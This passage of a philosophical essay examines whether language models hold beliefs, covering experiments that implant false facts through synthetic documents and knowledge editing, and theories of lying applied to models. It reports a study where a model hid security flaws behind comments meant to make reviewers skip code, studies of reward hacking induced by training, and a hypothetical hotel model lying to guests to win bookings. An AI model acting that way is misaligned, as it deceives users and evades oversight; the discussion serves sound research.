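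A human average would also hide important differences between topics. People are steady about arithmetic and less steady about how they would vote on a new tax, and some, like Juliet, are in between about racial equality. A model could be more coherent than most people when it estimates medical risks but much easier to talk out of its opinions. Averaging these results would not tell us what it believes about either subject, so the human comparison is most useful for one topic and one kind of situation at a time.

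The evidence best fits Schwitzgebel's view that attributing a belief requires enough coherence for the purpose of the attribution. A clinic that uses a model to decide which patients to test first mainly needs it to rank them consistently, and the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment came close to that. If the clinic also tells patients their percentage risk, those percentages also have to be accurate. A tutor for children needs to keep its correct answers when a child insists on a wrong one, so its developer should care more about tests of whether a model can be persuaded to change its answers. Someone who wants to know whether a model lied needs to know what it believed at the time, so the MASK benchmark checks whether a model's answers are consistent before counting a statement as a lie.

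A company could abuse this approach by waiting for the results and then choosing a purpose that its model happened to serve. It would be better to decide in advance which dispositions matter, in which situations, and how often they may fail. Any attribution of belief should then mention those limits.

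## Models trained to say something they do not reason from

The models in those experiments had whatever opinions their ordinary training gave them. Researchers can also train a model to accept a particular falsehood and then compare it with the original to see which dispositions changed. Often a model learns to assert a claim without learning to reason from it, and sometimes a model reasons from a claim that it rejects when asked.

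Several researchers have used the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The force between two objects is proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them, so doubling the distance reduces the force to 1/4. Under an inverse cube law, it would fall to 1/8. A model could state one law and calculate with the other, and its answer to a simple problem would show which one it had used.

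### Three ways to implant a claim

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on pairs of questions and answers. A researcher writes many versions of "How does gravity depend on distance?" and pairs each with an answer that gives the cube law. Training then adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. The training data include no force calculations, so the way the model calculates forces may stay the same.

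A second kind of method edits a stored fact directly. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, AlphaEdit. To make a model say that the capital of France is Rome, AlphaEdit treats the model's activations at the end of the word "France" as a key and changes a weight matrix so that this key leads to "Rome" instead of "Paris".

The third method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe in these steps:

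1. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and summarize it in a set of key facts.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and thinks of specific examples.
3. The language model writes many documents from each idea, then criticizes and revises them.
4. The researchers train the target model to predict these documents, as if they were part of its original training data.

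A document might be a lesson plan that uses the cube law without arguing for it. Wang and colleagues usually used 40,000 documents. At about 500 tokens each, the length that Slocum and colleagues report for theirs, this comes to

40,000 × 500 = 20,000,000 tokens.

Slocum and colleagues also mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a special marker. Without these steps, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

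### Facts that don't spread

Models often fail to use facts they have learned. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" don't learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, paired these at random, and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then gave a model a description to complete with the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

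The reversal curse persists, but researchers now understand it better. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on facts in one direction only, and it still almost never succeeded in reversing them. A different selection of training data raised its success rate to 50 percent. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to word order rather than to a poor understanding of how relations like "husband" and "wife" correspond. Training on both orders largely removed the failures.

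Models can also fail to combine two facts. To say where the director of a film was born, a model must identify the director and then recall their birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models that had stored both facts still failed when the second step did not fit the patterns in their training data. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen 2026), small models got better at such questions during training and then got worse, although they could still recall each fact. Both studies concern models that answer immediately. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that writing out the intermediate step helps, so models that reason in writing can avoid some of these failures.

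Knowledge editing has similar limits. A model edited to say that Rome is the capital of France should also stop telling tourists to visit Paris to see the French capital. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects, and reports that the leading editing methods often failed to produce them. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models edited with AlphaEdit and two older methods often answered the edited question correctly but struggled to reason from the new fact, even when they reasoned step by step.

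The same paper compares models trained on direct questions about the new facts with models trained on questions that required reasoning from them. Both groups recalled the facts about equally well, but the second was much better at using them. A newer editing method, *EngramEdit* (2026), lets models use edited facts in written chains of reasoning up to four steps long. Good recall is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason from a fact, but training can improve both.

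### What models learn from documents

Synthetic documents work partly through out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training that doesn't appear in the conversation. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude reward hacks, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but in these preliminary results the models did it more or less often depending on what the documents said.

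Wang and colleagues define believing a fact in roughly dispositional terms, as behaving consistently with it "in a wide range of contexts". They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models on falsehoods, then gave them two multiple-choice tests and one with open questions. In a fourth test, the models read detailed descriptions of the true and false versions and judged which was more likely. The models accepted most of the falsehoods, but in the fourth test they chose the false version less often as the claims became less plausible.

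Haiku used the cube law of gravity to solve a physics problem, but identified it as false when shown both versions of the law side by side.

Wang and colleagues found a similar split in an experiment on catching malicious models. They implanted in a model the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", then told it in a system prompt to hide security flaws in its code. The model sometimes added such comments, although it almost always rejected the claim when it compared the two versions. However, a model that had only read the claim in its system prompt also added them. Acting on a claim for one task may therefore show only acceptance, in Bratman's sense of treating something as settled for a practical purpose.

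### Testing how deep an implanted claim goes

Slocum and colleagues examined whether implanted claims behave like knowledge from ordinary training. They implanted 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, using synthetic documents, AlphaEdit, or the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts. The falsehoods included false news from after the model's training data ended, false versions of earlier events, subtle technical errors (for example, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), and egregious errors like the cube law.

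They first tested generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. For the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to, in separate tests, write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hotter ovens wear out. Models trained on documents and models given a persuasive system prompt usually answered in line with the claim, though both did worse on practical tasks involving egregious claims. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three kinds of test.

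To test robustness, the researchers told a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, had it look for errors in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Models with only a system prompt often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was egregiously false. The model trained on the cube law used it in physics problems but identified it as an error in someone else's text, much as Haiku had rejected it in the comparison.

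More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3 32B think for up to about 1,200 tokens and encouraged it to look for contradictions, but it changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. In one case, it mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F and still decided on 450°F. This may show a firm belief, or only that the model's training hadn't taught it to question itself.

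The test of internal representation used probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. The probes classified most implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from documents or from a system prompt. But models had often abandoned the prompted claims under pressure, so when such a probe classifies a claim as true, that is weak evidence that the model believes it.

A stricter test used 20 false and 20 true claims implanted in Llama 3.1 8B, along with 20 facts that the researchers had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the claims implanted with synthetic documents, however, the probes missed all the false reports of events after the training data ended and three of the five false versions of earlier events. Even a probe's success does not show that the model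 disbelieves the claim, because the probe may have detected traces of the documents' style, which used unusually many words for surprise.

The experiment that best separates assertion from inference varied how diverse the training texts were. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 texts in every condition. In one condition, all the texts were paraphrases of the same description, and in the others they came from a growing number of different instructions. Greater variety made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved performance on the tests of generality. A model trained on thousands of paraphrases of one description seems to learn mainly what to say about it.

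Varied conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents when the model learned to predict both sides, so the question-and-answer format is apparently not the cause. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also trained on conversations, which expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The effect was weaker on questions less related to the training topics, but it still appeared in a separate task that measured gender bias.

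A new belief should also change related beliefs without changing unrelated ones. Someone who comes to think that cakes need to bake at 450°F should revise her estimate of a bakery's energy bills, but not her belief about the capital of Peru. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, related beliefs in a model with 3 billion weights changed in the expected direction, but so did some beliefs that should have stayed the same. In a model with 8 billion weights, unrelated beliefs were better preserved, but related ones didn't always change when they should have.

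### Pretending to believe

A model might pass many of these tests by playing a role. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* repeated Wang and colleagues' four tests with a false claim about honey spoiling. Llama scored 100 percent on all four when a system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true, which was better than it did after fine-tuning on 10,000 documents. The tests therefore can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is pretending to. The post proposes checking whether a model acts on a claim even when this conflicts with another of its goals, such as protecting users from harm.

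Slocum and colleagues ran more demanding tests of robustness. When they told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on ordinary questions but badly when they asked it to scrutinize its reasoning. When every training document began with a notice that its contents were false, models still absorbed all but the egregious claims, although they readily recognized the documents as false when asked. But when the training conversations told the model to pretend that the claim was true, it didn't accept the claim afterward. Similarly, people can pick up false history from a film they know is fiction, while an actor in the film may remember that her lines were part of a role.

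Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe any claim placed in a particular part of its system prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false claims, placing the relevant claim before each document, and then tested it on new claims. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

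On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the model came close to models trained separately on each claim, except for events after its training data ended. It gave in more easily than they did when users pushed back. The researchers then rewarded it for using a claim without citing the prompt. It cited the prompt less often, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure less trustworthy. A model rewarded for passing a few test questions may have changed only its answers to those questions.

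### What a model learns next

A belief also affects what someone learns from later experience. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this using reward hacking. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can become malicious in other ways, like the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code. Earlier researchers had found that a system prompt saying the cheating is acceptable can prevent the malice. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent it by implanting the idea beforehand instead.

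Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. By the usual measures this worked, since the model approved of reward hacking when asked, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debate. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing coding tests that were deliberately wrong, so that it learned to cheat. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misaligned behavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without them. Models given a protective system prompt behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat.

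Training on documents could steer a model's later learning when the documents didn't conflict with an existing association. About 19,000 other documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents that then learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, similarly found that identical fine-tuning can give two models different values if they were first trained on documents about different specifications of how they should behave.

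We could describe the first result as a missing disposition. Suppose a man sincerely says that bluffing at poker is fine, but after a season of bluffing he begins to deceive his friends. We might suspect that he had never fully separated bluffing from dishonesty. The comparison is imperfect because training changes a model's weights directly, while the man's habits change partly through how he interprets his actions. Jose and Stastny also used only one model and one set of tasks. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a model has every disposition we associate with the belief just because it passes tests of assertion, inference and robustness.

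### Four profiles of one implanted claim

The table applies these distinctions to the cube law. It assumes that each pattern is stable and that the model isn't playing a role.

| Profile | The law it states | Force at twice the distance | Dispositional description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts and infers | Inverse cube | 1/8 | Believes* the cube law |
| Asserts only | Inverse cube | 1/4 | In between if it can state and defend the law in many ways; otherwise no belief |
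| Infers only | Inverse square | 1/8 | In between |
| Neither | Inverse square | 1/4 | Doesn't believe the cube law |

A narrow dispositionalist can drop the asterisk in the first row. On Schwitzgebel's original account, even the model in that row is at best an in-between believer if it has no conscious experience. Real models also fall between the rows, because they may draw some conclusions and miss others.

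The model that reasons from the cube law without asserting it is like Ryle's skater, who insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge. If the model uses the law in every calculation, an engineer relying on its figures should treat it as believing the law, whatever it says. Haiku nearly fit this profile, but it rejected the law only when it was comparing the two versions.

The second row covers several cases. A model that produces "inverse cube" only after the exact question it was trained on has a habit of speech and doesn't believe the law, like someone who has memorized a sentence in a language she doesn't speak. A second model might state the law in any wording, explain it and defend it against objections, but still answer 1/4. This is partial belief, since these dispositions are a substantial part of the stereotype. The model meets Schwitzgebel's first condition for belief*, which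 concerns direct questions, but fails the requirement that it rarely contradict what plainly follows from the claim. Its calculations also suggest that it has kept much of its belief in the inverse square law.

Daphne Barrington's film is different because the model has no earlier belief about who directed it, and so no rival claim to reason from. A model that says she directed the film, but can't name her when asked for the director, is closer to the child who knows the date of the Pilgrims' landing and little else about it. We could say it believes she directed the film if we only want to know how it will answer questions about her, but not if we want it to compile an index of directors.

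Philosophers who prioritize sincere assertion may count the second model as a full believer in the cube law. Marcus would object that assent doesn't settle what anyone believes. Describing the model as in between believing and not believing the law seems better than either view, as long as we also say what the model does with the law.

### Poor recall or missing belief

A model may fail to draw a conclusion because it doesn't retrieve a belief it has. People's recall is often one-sided too. A student of Spanish may translate "ventana" as "window" at once but be unable to think of "ventana" when asked for the Spanish word for "window". We would normally say that she has trouble recalling the word, not that she has no belief about what it means. The reversal curse looks like a similar failure of recall.

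*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) supports this explanation in some cases. After models had learned new facts from a passage, they did much worse on questions about facts that came late in it. Their scores on two measures of similarity to the correct answer fell by up to 38.3 and 56.0 percent. The models recalled the facts when the researchers put the earlier part of the passage before the question, so they had retained the information even though the question alone didn't elicit it.

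Human cases also show the limits of this defense. If an ordinary reminder brings a belief back, as the sight of a cake might remind Frances of Harry's birthday, we can excuse the lapse. But if only one rare cue works, as with the old man who needs to hear a particular song, we no longer say without qualification that the person believes it, because part of believing something is being able to bring it to mind when it matters. So poor recall can put someone in between believing and not believing, rather than excuse the lapse.

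Zhang and Chen's models could recall each of two facts and still fail to combine them. People do this too. A woman may know that the museum closes on Mondays and that tomorrow is Monday, yet plan to visit it tomorrow. One such mistake doesn't show that she lacks either belief. But if she went every Monday and was surprised each time to find it locked, we would have much more reason to say that she only partly believed it was closed on Mondays.

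In other cases, the model recalls the claim but rejects it. *CRANE* (2026) describes models that process both images and text and reason in writing before they answer. When an edited fact conflicted with an image, the reasoning sometimes rejected the fact, even though the model had stored the edit correctly. Better recall wouldn't prevent this. The rejection isn't necessarily a defect, since the image is evidence against the edited fact.

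To test whether a model answers 1/4 because it fails to recall the cube law, we could remind it of the law without giving the formula. Suppose the training documents credited the law to an invented physicist. We could mention her name and then ask for the force at twice the distance. The original model would not associate the name with the law, so if the trained model changed its answer to 1/8, it would have recalled the law from its training. Asking the model to state the law first would be a weaker test, because it might then answer 1/8 only by using the formula it had just written, as the original model could do with a formula supplied by a user.

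## Lying by speakers who only partly believe

Suppose Ryle's skater tells his children that the ice will hold, then calls them away from the middle of the pond. It is unclear whether he has lied. A lie has to conflict with what the speaker thinks, but his words conflict with only some of what he is disposed to think and do. Most definitions of lying don't settle whether a speaker like him is lying.

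### The standard definition

The classic definition goes back to Augustine. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, puts it as follows. A speaker S lies to a hearer A about p if and only if

- S states p,
- S believes p to be false, and
- S intends A to believe p.

The requirement that S believe p to be false, called the insincerity condition, separates lying from merely misleading someone. In a well-known story, Saint Athanasius's pursuers met him on the Nile and, not recognizing him, asked whether Athanasius was nearby. He replied that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. He deceived them, but he believed what he said, so most philosophers say he didn't lie.

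On most versions of the definition, p doesn't have to be false. Stokke's *Lying and Insincerity* (2018) describes a politician who has read intelligence reports and believes that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction, but tells the public that it does. The reports later turn out to be mistaken. Stokke thinks the politician lied even though he happened to say something true.

Whether lying requires an intention to deceive is more controversial because of bald-faced lies, which speakers tell even though everyone present knows the truth. In one of the *Godfather* films, a witness called Pentangeli has given a written statement that he knew the Mafia boss Michael Corleone. He then testifies, in front of people who know this, that he never knew any godfather, and he doesn't expect anyone to believe him. Stokke therefore requires only that the speaker propose to make p common ground, meaning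 something everyone will treat as accepted whether or not they believe it, instead of requiring an intention to deceive. Pentangeli wants the official proceedings to continue as if he had never known Corleone.

Some philosophers resist this argument. Jessica Keiser denies that bald-faced lies are assertions, but *Don't be deceived* replies that someone who tells one would have to defend his claim if challenged, just as if he had asserted it. A reviewer of *Lying and Insincerity* suggests that Pentangeli's denial may still deceive people by making them wonder whether his earlier statement was sincere. However, Marsili, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Lying and Insincerity*, reports growing agreement that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. Most experiments also find that ordinary people count bald-faced lies as lies.

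### Lying with a middling credence

The insincerity condition assumes that a speaker either believes p or believes that p is false. But suppose Nina has a credence of 0.3 that the pharmacy is open on Sundays. Her roommate Leo asks whether it is, and she says "It's open" because she wants him out of the apartment. She seems to be lying, even though she isn't certain that it's closed and might not even say that she believes it is.

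The philosopher Thomas Carson suggested two ways of changing the condition. On his stronger version, a liar believes that p is false or probably false. Marsili objects that the boundary is arbitrary. If "probably" means a credence of at least 0.75, then Nina, who is only 0.7 confident that the pharmacy is closed, isn't lying. On Carson's weaker version, a liar merely doesn't believe that p is true, so people who have no opinion about what they are saying can count as liars. In Marsili's example, a politician who doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for declares that LGBT rights are central to his party. Marsili calls this bullshit, following Harry Frankfurt, and doesn't count it as lying.

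Marsili's own proposal, the comparative insincerity condition, is that a liar is more confident that p is false than that it is true. Nina meets this condition because her confidence is 0.7 that p is false and 0.3 that it is true. The politician doesn't meet it, and neither does someone with a credence of exactly 0.5. Nobody can feel the difference between credences of 0.49 and 0.51, so Marsili allows that there are borderline cases around 0.5 and that a lie becomes clearer as the speaker's credence in p falls.

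The strength of the statement matters too. Marsili argues in *Lying and Certainty* that words like "certainly" and "perhaps" change both how much confidence a speaker expresses and how firmly she commits herself to p. Someone who says "Perhaps I'll buy you an elephant tomorrow" hasn't promised anything. "Perhaps" can also turn an assertion into a supposition, which may be misleading but isn't a lie. This difference in commitment explains why exaggerating one's confidence usually seems worse than playing it down. If Nina's credence were 0.75, "certainly" (expressing 1) and "perhaps" (expressing 0.5) would misstate it by the same amount, but "certainly" would commit her to much more.

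### Krauss's condition and the replies

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, holds that liars are blameworthy because we need accurate credences to get what we want, and a liar expects to make the credences of anyone who trusts her less accurate. He calls this loss of accuracy epistemic damage. His condition for lying is that, by the speaker's own estimate, the expected epistemic damage to the hearer with respect to p, if the hearer trusts her, is greater than zero.

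Krauss doesn't depend on any particular measure of accuracy. A common choice is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth is 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false. For a speaker with credence *c*, the expected inaccuracy of a hearer with credence *h* is then

*c*(1 − *h*)² + (1 − *c*)*h*² = (*h* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

If her statement moves the hearer from *h* to *h*′, the term *c*(1 − *c*) cancels out, and the expected damage is

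(*h*′ − *c*)² − (*h* − *c*)².

The expected damage is positive whenever the speaker expects the hearer to end up further from the speaker's own credence than he started. Suppose Nina's credence that it's open is 0.3 and Leo's is 0.5. If she expects a flat "It's open" to raise his credence to 0.9, the expected damage is 0.6² − 0.2² = 0.32. If she expects "I think it's open" to raise it only to 0.6, the expected damage is 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05.

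Krauss uses a similar case against Marsili. A speaker whose credence in p is 0.51 asserts p to a hearer whose credence is 0.5, expecting the hearer's credence to rise to 0.8. She is slightly more confident that p is true than that it is false, so by Marsili's account she isn't lying. Krauss thinks she is blameworthy in the same way as a liar, because she expects her hearer to become much too confident.

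Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, gives counterexamples to Krauss's condition. Suppose a speaker is certain that p is true but tells a hearer that it is false, knowing that the hearer is already certain it's false. This is clearly a lie, yet the hearer's credence can't get any less accurate. In another case, speaker and hearer both have a credence of 0.8 in p. The speaker asserts p, expecting the hearer to become slightly more confident. She expects to do some epistemic damage, although she is trying to tell the truth. Krauss offers only a necessary condition for lying, so he doesn't have to call her a liar, but his explanation of why lying is wrong also applies to her.

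In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili builds on Benton's reply. He argues that a condition some lies don't meet can't identify what is wrong with lying as such. In his view, every lie breaks a norm of sincerity, and the violation is worse the more confident the speaker is that p is false. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and he thinks Krauss's measure may help explain what is wrong with those attempts. This division is sensible because it lets us criticize the speaker with a credence of 0.51 for overstating her case without calling her a liar.

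Krauss's measure is also useful when a liar wants only to create doubt. In one of Marsili's examples, Pietro has won a lottery and is about to mail in his ticket. Luca gives him a different address, so that Pietro will go to an internet café to check and Luca can steal the ticket. Luca wants to make Pietro less sure of the right address, but not to make him believe the false one, since Pietro would then mail the ticket there. Marsili counts this as deception, and it also meets Krauss's condition.

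### Jung's subtraction

Jung, in *Gradual Lies*, a conference abstract from 2026, proposes that lying itself comes in degrees:

degree of lying = degree of assertion − degree of belief.

Phrases like "I swear" strengthen an assertion, and phrases like "I think" weaken it. Jung doesn't assign numbers to these strengths, but if a flat assertion has a strength of 1 and one with "I think" has 0.6, Nina's two possible answers compare as follows.

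| Account | "It's open" | "I think it's open" |
|---|---|---|
| Marsili | A lie, because 0.7 is greater than 0.3 | A less serious lie if "I think" leaves her committed enough, otherwise only misleading |
| Krauss | Meets the condition, with expected damage of 0.32 | Meets the condition, with expected damage of 0.05 |
| Jung | A lie of degree 0.7 | A lie of degree 0.3 |

Marsili's verdict on "I think" also depends on what Leo asked. If he had asked for Nina's opinion, "I think it's open" would be a report about her own mind, and she would be fairly sure the report was false.

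Jung's formula captures how some lies are stronger than others, but it can give overconfidence and disbelief the same score. A flat statement made with a credence of 0.5 scores 0.5, and so does an "I think" from someone with a credence of 0.1, though only the second speaker thinks her claim is probably false. Jung also points out that people almost never have a credence of 1. Without a threshold, the formula therefore makes nearly every flat assertion a slight lie.

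Jung's main objection to Krauss is that bald-faced lies don't leave anyone worse off. But Krauss's condition is about what would happen if the audience trusted the speaker, and he worded it that way so it wouldn't exclude bald-faced lies. If Pentangeli's audience trusted him, their beliefs would become less accurate. Benton's example of a hearer who is already certain of the falsehood is a better objection.

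### Speakers with more than one credence

These three accounts work for Nina because she has a single credence. Tom's credence that the ferry runs on Mondays is 0.95 at home and 0.05 at the office. Suppose he tells someone "It runs on Mondays", which would raise the listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.9. We could apply the accounts to Tom's average credence or to his credence in each place.

| Credence used | Marsili | Expected damage (Krauss) | Degree of lying (Jung) |
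|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 0.5 | Borderline | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| At home, 0.95 | Not a lie | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| At the office, 0.05 | A lie | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Tom's average credence gives the wrong answer in both places. At home, he sincerely says what he thinks. At the office, he would say the same words while almost sure they were false, perhaps to get rid of a colleague. The accounts work well again if we use his credence when he speaks.

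A single number for a speaker's degree of confidence can't describe both what she says and what she does when the two conflict in the same setting. Suppose a friend at lunch asks Geraldine whether her son smokes marijuana. Geraldine says he doesn't and feels sure of it, but she keeps the friend away from his bedroom, which smells of smoke.

### Whether it is indeterminate that she lied

Since Geraldine is in between believing and not believing what she said, it might be neither quite true nor quite false that she lied. Marsili accepts borderline lies, but in his cases the speaker is unsure. Geraldine feels sure, so the vagueness would come from the conflict among her dispositions.

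This may be the right answer in some cases, but it can't be right for every in-between believer. Juliet, who affirms racial equality but acts otherwise, is in between, yet Schwitzgebel describes her as sincere when she argues for equality. In other cases, an in-between believer is clearly lying. Suppose the man who has half forgotten Konstantin's surname sees it on a name tag at a reunion, recognizes it, and tells another guest that Konstantin is called something else. He has lied, even though he couldn't have recalled the name an hour earlier.

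Carson's weaker condition, which requires only that the speaker not believe what she says, fits this case even less well. It isn't quite right to say that Juliet believes in racial equality, so under this condition she would come close to lying whenever she defends racial equality.

### Whether her judgment decides

We could instead say that sincerity depends on what a speaker judges when she speaks rather than on her standing belief. Stokke defends such a view, which he calls shallow insincerity. On his view, a speaker who consciously believes that p is false is insincere in asserting p, even if her unconscious beliefs support p to some extent. The view bases sincerity on attitudes we can reasonably hold her responsible for.

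Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, gives two examples that support such a view. Michael mistakenly thinks that he likes cherries, and says "Cherries, yummy". Sara mistakenly thinks that she dislikes vanilla ice cream. She wants to stop its production, and tells the guards at the factory that she loves it so that they will let her in. On the orthodox account, people are sincere if and only if they are in the state of mind that their words express, so Michael is insincere and Sara is sincere. This seems the wrong way around. Ridge (2006), in *Sincerity and Expressivism*, proposes that people are sincere if and only if they believe that they have the state of mind they believe their words express. On that account, Michael is sincere and Sara isn't.

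Eriksson thinks people use "sincere" in several senses, which suit different purposes and give different answers about Geraldine, so he doesn't conclude that the orthodox account is wrong. If sincerity means having the belief one expresses, she is in between sincere and insincere. If it means presenting oneself as one takes oneself to be, she is sincere. In a more demanding sense, a sincere speaker must also be justified in presenting herself as she does. Eriksson's example is David, who has promised his wife many times to stop sleeping with other women and has always failed. He may mean it each time, but by now he has no good reason to think he will keep his word. Geraldine has seen her son come home with bloodshot eyes, so she isn't sincere in this sense either.

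The appeal to judgment has its own difficulties. Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, argue that the simple belief account and four alternatives all face counterexamples. On one alternative, an insincere speaker doesn't assent to what she asserts, and on another, she doesn't believe that she believes it. A more ordinary problem is that people often lie without thinking. A receptionist who tells every caller that his boss is out may not consciously judge anything about where she is. To count him as a liar, we have to consider what he would judge if he thought about it, which is a fact about his dispositions.

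### Whether her active dispositions decide

Another option is to look at the dispositions that are active when the person speaks. In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson (2023) calls a belief activated if it is ready to influence what someone thinks and does. The activation is implicit if the person isn't disposed to ascribe the belief to himself. In one of his examples, a man is convinced that his friend Peg should get a golden bathtub for her birthday, but would be ashamed to admit it. He says "A golden bathtub would be nice" and tells himself he is only making a suggestion. Unnsteinsson argues that implicit states like this can determine what a speaker means and whether he is sincere.

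Geraldine's denial could then be insincere even though it feels honest to her, since part of her behavior at lunch depends on her son's smoking. This may be reasonable as an account of sincerity, but it would be too harsh as an account of lying. Juliet might be defending racial equality while her bias affected how she responded to a Black student in the room. If that made her a liar, she couldn't avoid lying even by trying her best to say what she thought. Marsili sets self-deception aside by requiring that a liar knowingly meet the insincerity condition.

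The most plausible test for lying is what the speaker would judge about p in that setting if she stopped to consider it. Tom lies at the office because he would judge there that the ferry doesn't run. Geraldine doesn't lie if she would still judge, on reflection, that her son doesn't smoke. Her behavior is still evidence of what she would judge. If she would admit, when pressed, that she was hiding the smell, we should suspect she knew what she was doing. If her judgment would waver however long she thought about it, it is indeterminate whether she lied.

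A speaker can pass this test and still treat people badly. Suppose Tom has noticed that he changes his mind about the ferry schedule on the way to work, and a tourist emails him at the office to ask whether the ferry runs on Mondays. He could wait until he got home and then tell her, with complete conviction, that it does. He wouldn't be lying, but he would have no right to sound so sure. To be candid, he would have to tell her that he is sure of it at home and sure of the opposite at work. "I think" and "perhaps" wouldn't convey this, because they would make him sound steadily unsure, like Marta.

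## Whether a language model can lie or only assert unstably

If Tom tells a colleague at the office that the ferry runs on Mondays, he is lying, because at the office he would judge that it doesn't. It is harder to say whether a language model lies when it tells one user that a herbal remedy prevents colds and tells another that it doesn't. If the model has no settled belief about the remedy, neither statement contradicts anything it believes, so neither is a lie on the standard definition. But the model might have believed all along that the remedy doesn't prevent colds and told the first user what she wanted to hear, in which case it lied to her.

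In reply to the argument from instability, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's answers may vary while its goal, such as pleasing the user, stays the same. In that case, the variation is evidence that the model lies, not that it lacks beliefs.

We can partly check this suggestion. A model that lies to please people should change its answer when users' wishes differ, and not otherwise. That pattern fits the model that endorsed the remedy to an enthusiast. It doesn't fit ChatGPT 4.5's answers about waffles and eggs, which varied although the question stayed the same. And even if a model's answers always followed users' wishes, the users might be changing what each instance believes.

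### Three profiles

The dispositional account suggests that we can distinguish a language model that lies from one that only asserts unstably by looking at what else changes when its assertion changes. This is a philosophical analysis, not an established test.

Suppose a hotel uses a model to answer guests' questions and organize its staff. The model has read that the pool will be closed for repairs throughout July. A guest asks whether she can swim there on July 10, and the model says the pool will be open. The table shows three ways the rest of its behavior might look.

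| Disposition | Lie | Changed belief or role | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tells the guest | Open | Open | Open |
| What it tells a staff member who asks | Closed | Open | Closed, or open if she rewords the question |
| Its estimate of the towels needed in July | Low | High | High |
| The lifeguard shifts it schedules for July | None | Full | None |

In the first case, the hotel has told the model to get as many bookings as it can. The model assures the guest that she can swim, but it orders few towels and warns reception that she may complain. This fits the pattern of a lie, because only the model's statements to guests have changed, and the change helps it get bookings.

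In the second case, the guest has forwarded a message from the manager saying that the builders finished early. The model orders more towels and schedules lifeguards. It has changed its mind, so it isn't lying even if the guest forged the message. A change of role can look the same while it lasts, since a model pretending to run a hotel with a year-round pool might also schedule lifeguards. As with other suspected masks, we can check by ending the role-play and seeing whether the original answer returns.

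In the third case, nobody has sent a message or started a game, and the model's responses don't follow anyone's wishes. The model is in between believing and not believing that the pool will be closed, and the guest has received an unreliable answer rather than a lie. An in-between speaker can still lie, as the man who half remembered Konstantin's surname did, but only if it would reach a steady judgment in the setting where it speaks.

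The staff member's question matters because a mismatch between words and reasoning isn't enough for a lie. A model trained to recite the inverse cube law of gravity may still calculate with the inverse square law. But it recites the cube law to everyone, whereas the hotel's model gives a different answer once it has no booking to win. This check would miss a model that told everyone the same lie, so we would have to rely on its reasoning and actions, and look for a motive it might have to lie.

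### How MASK measures lying

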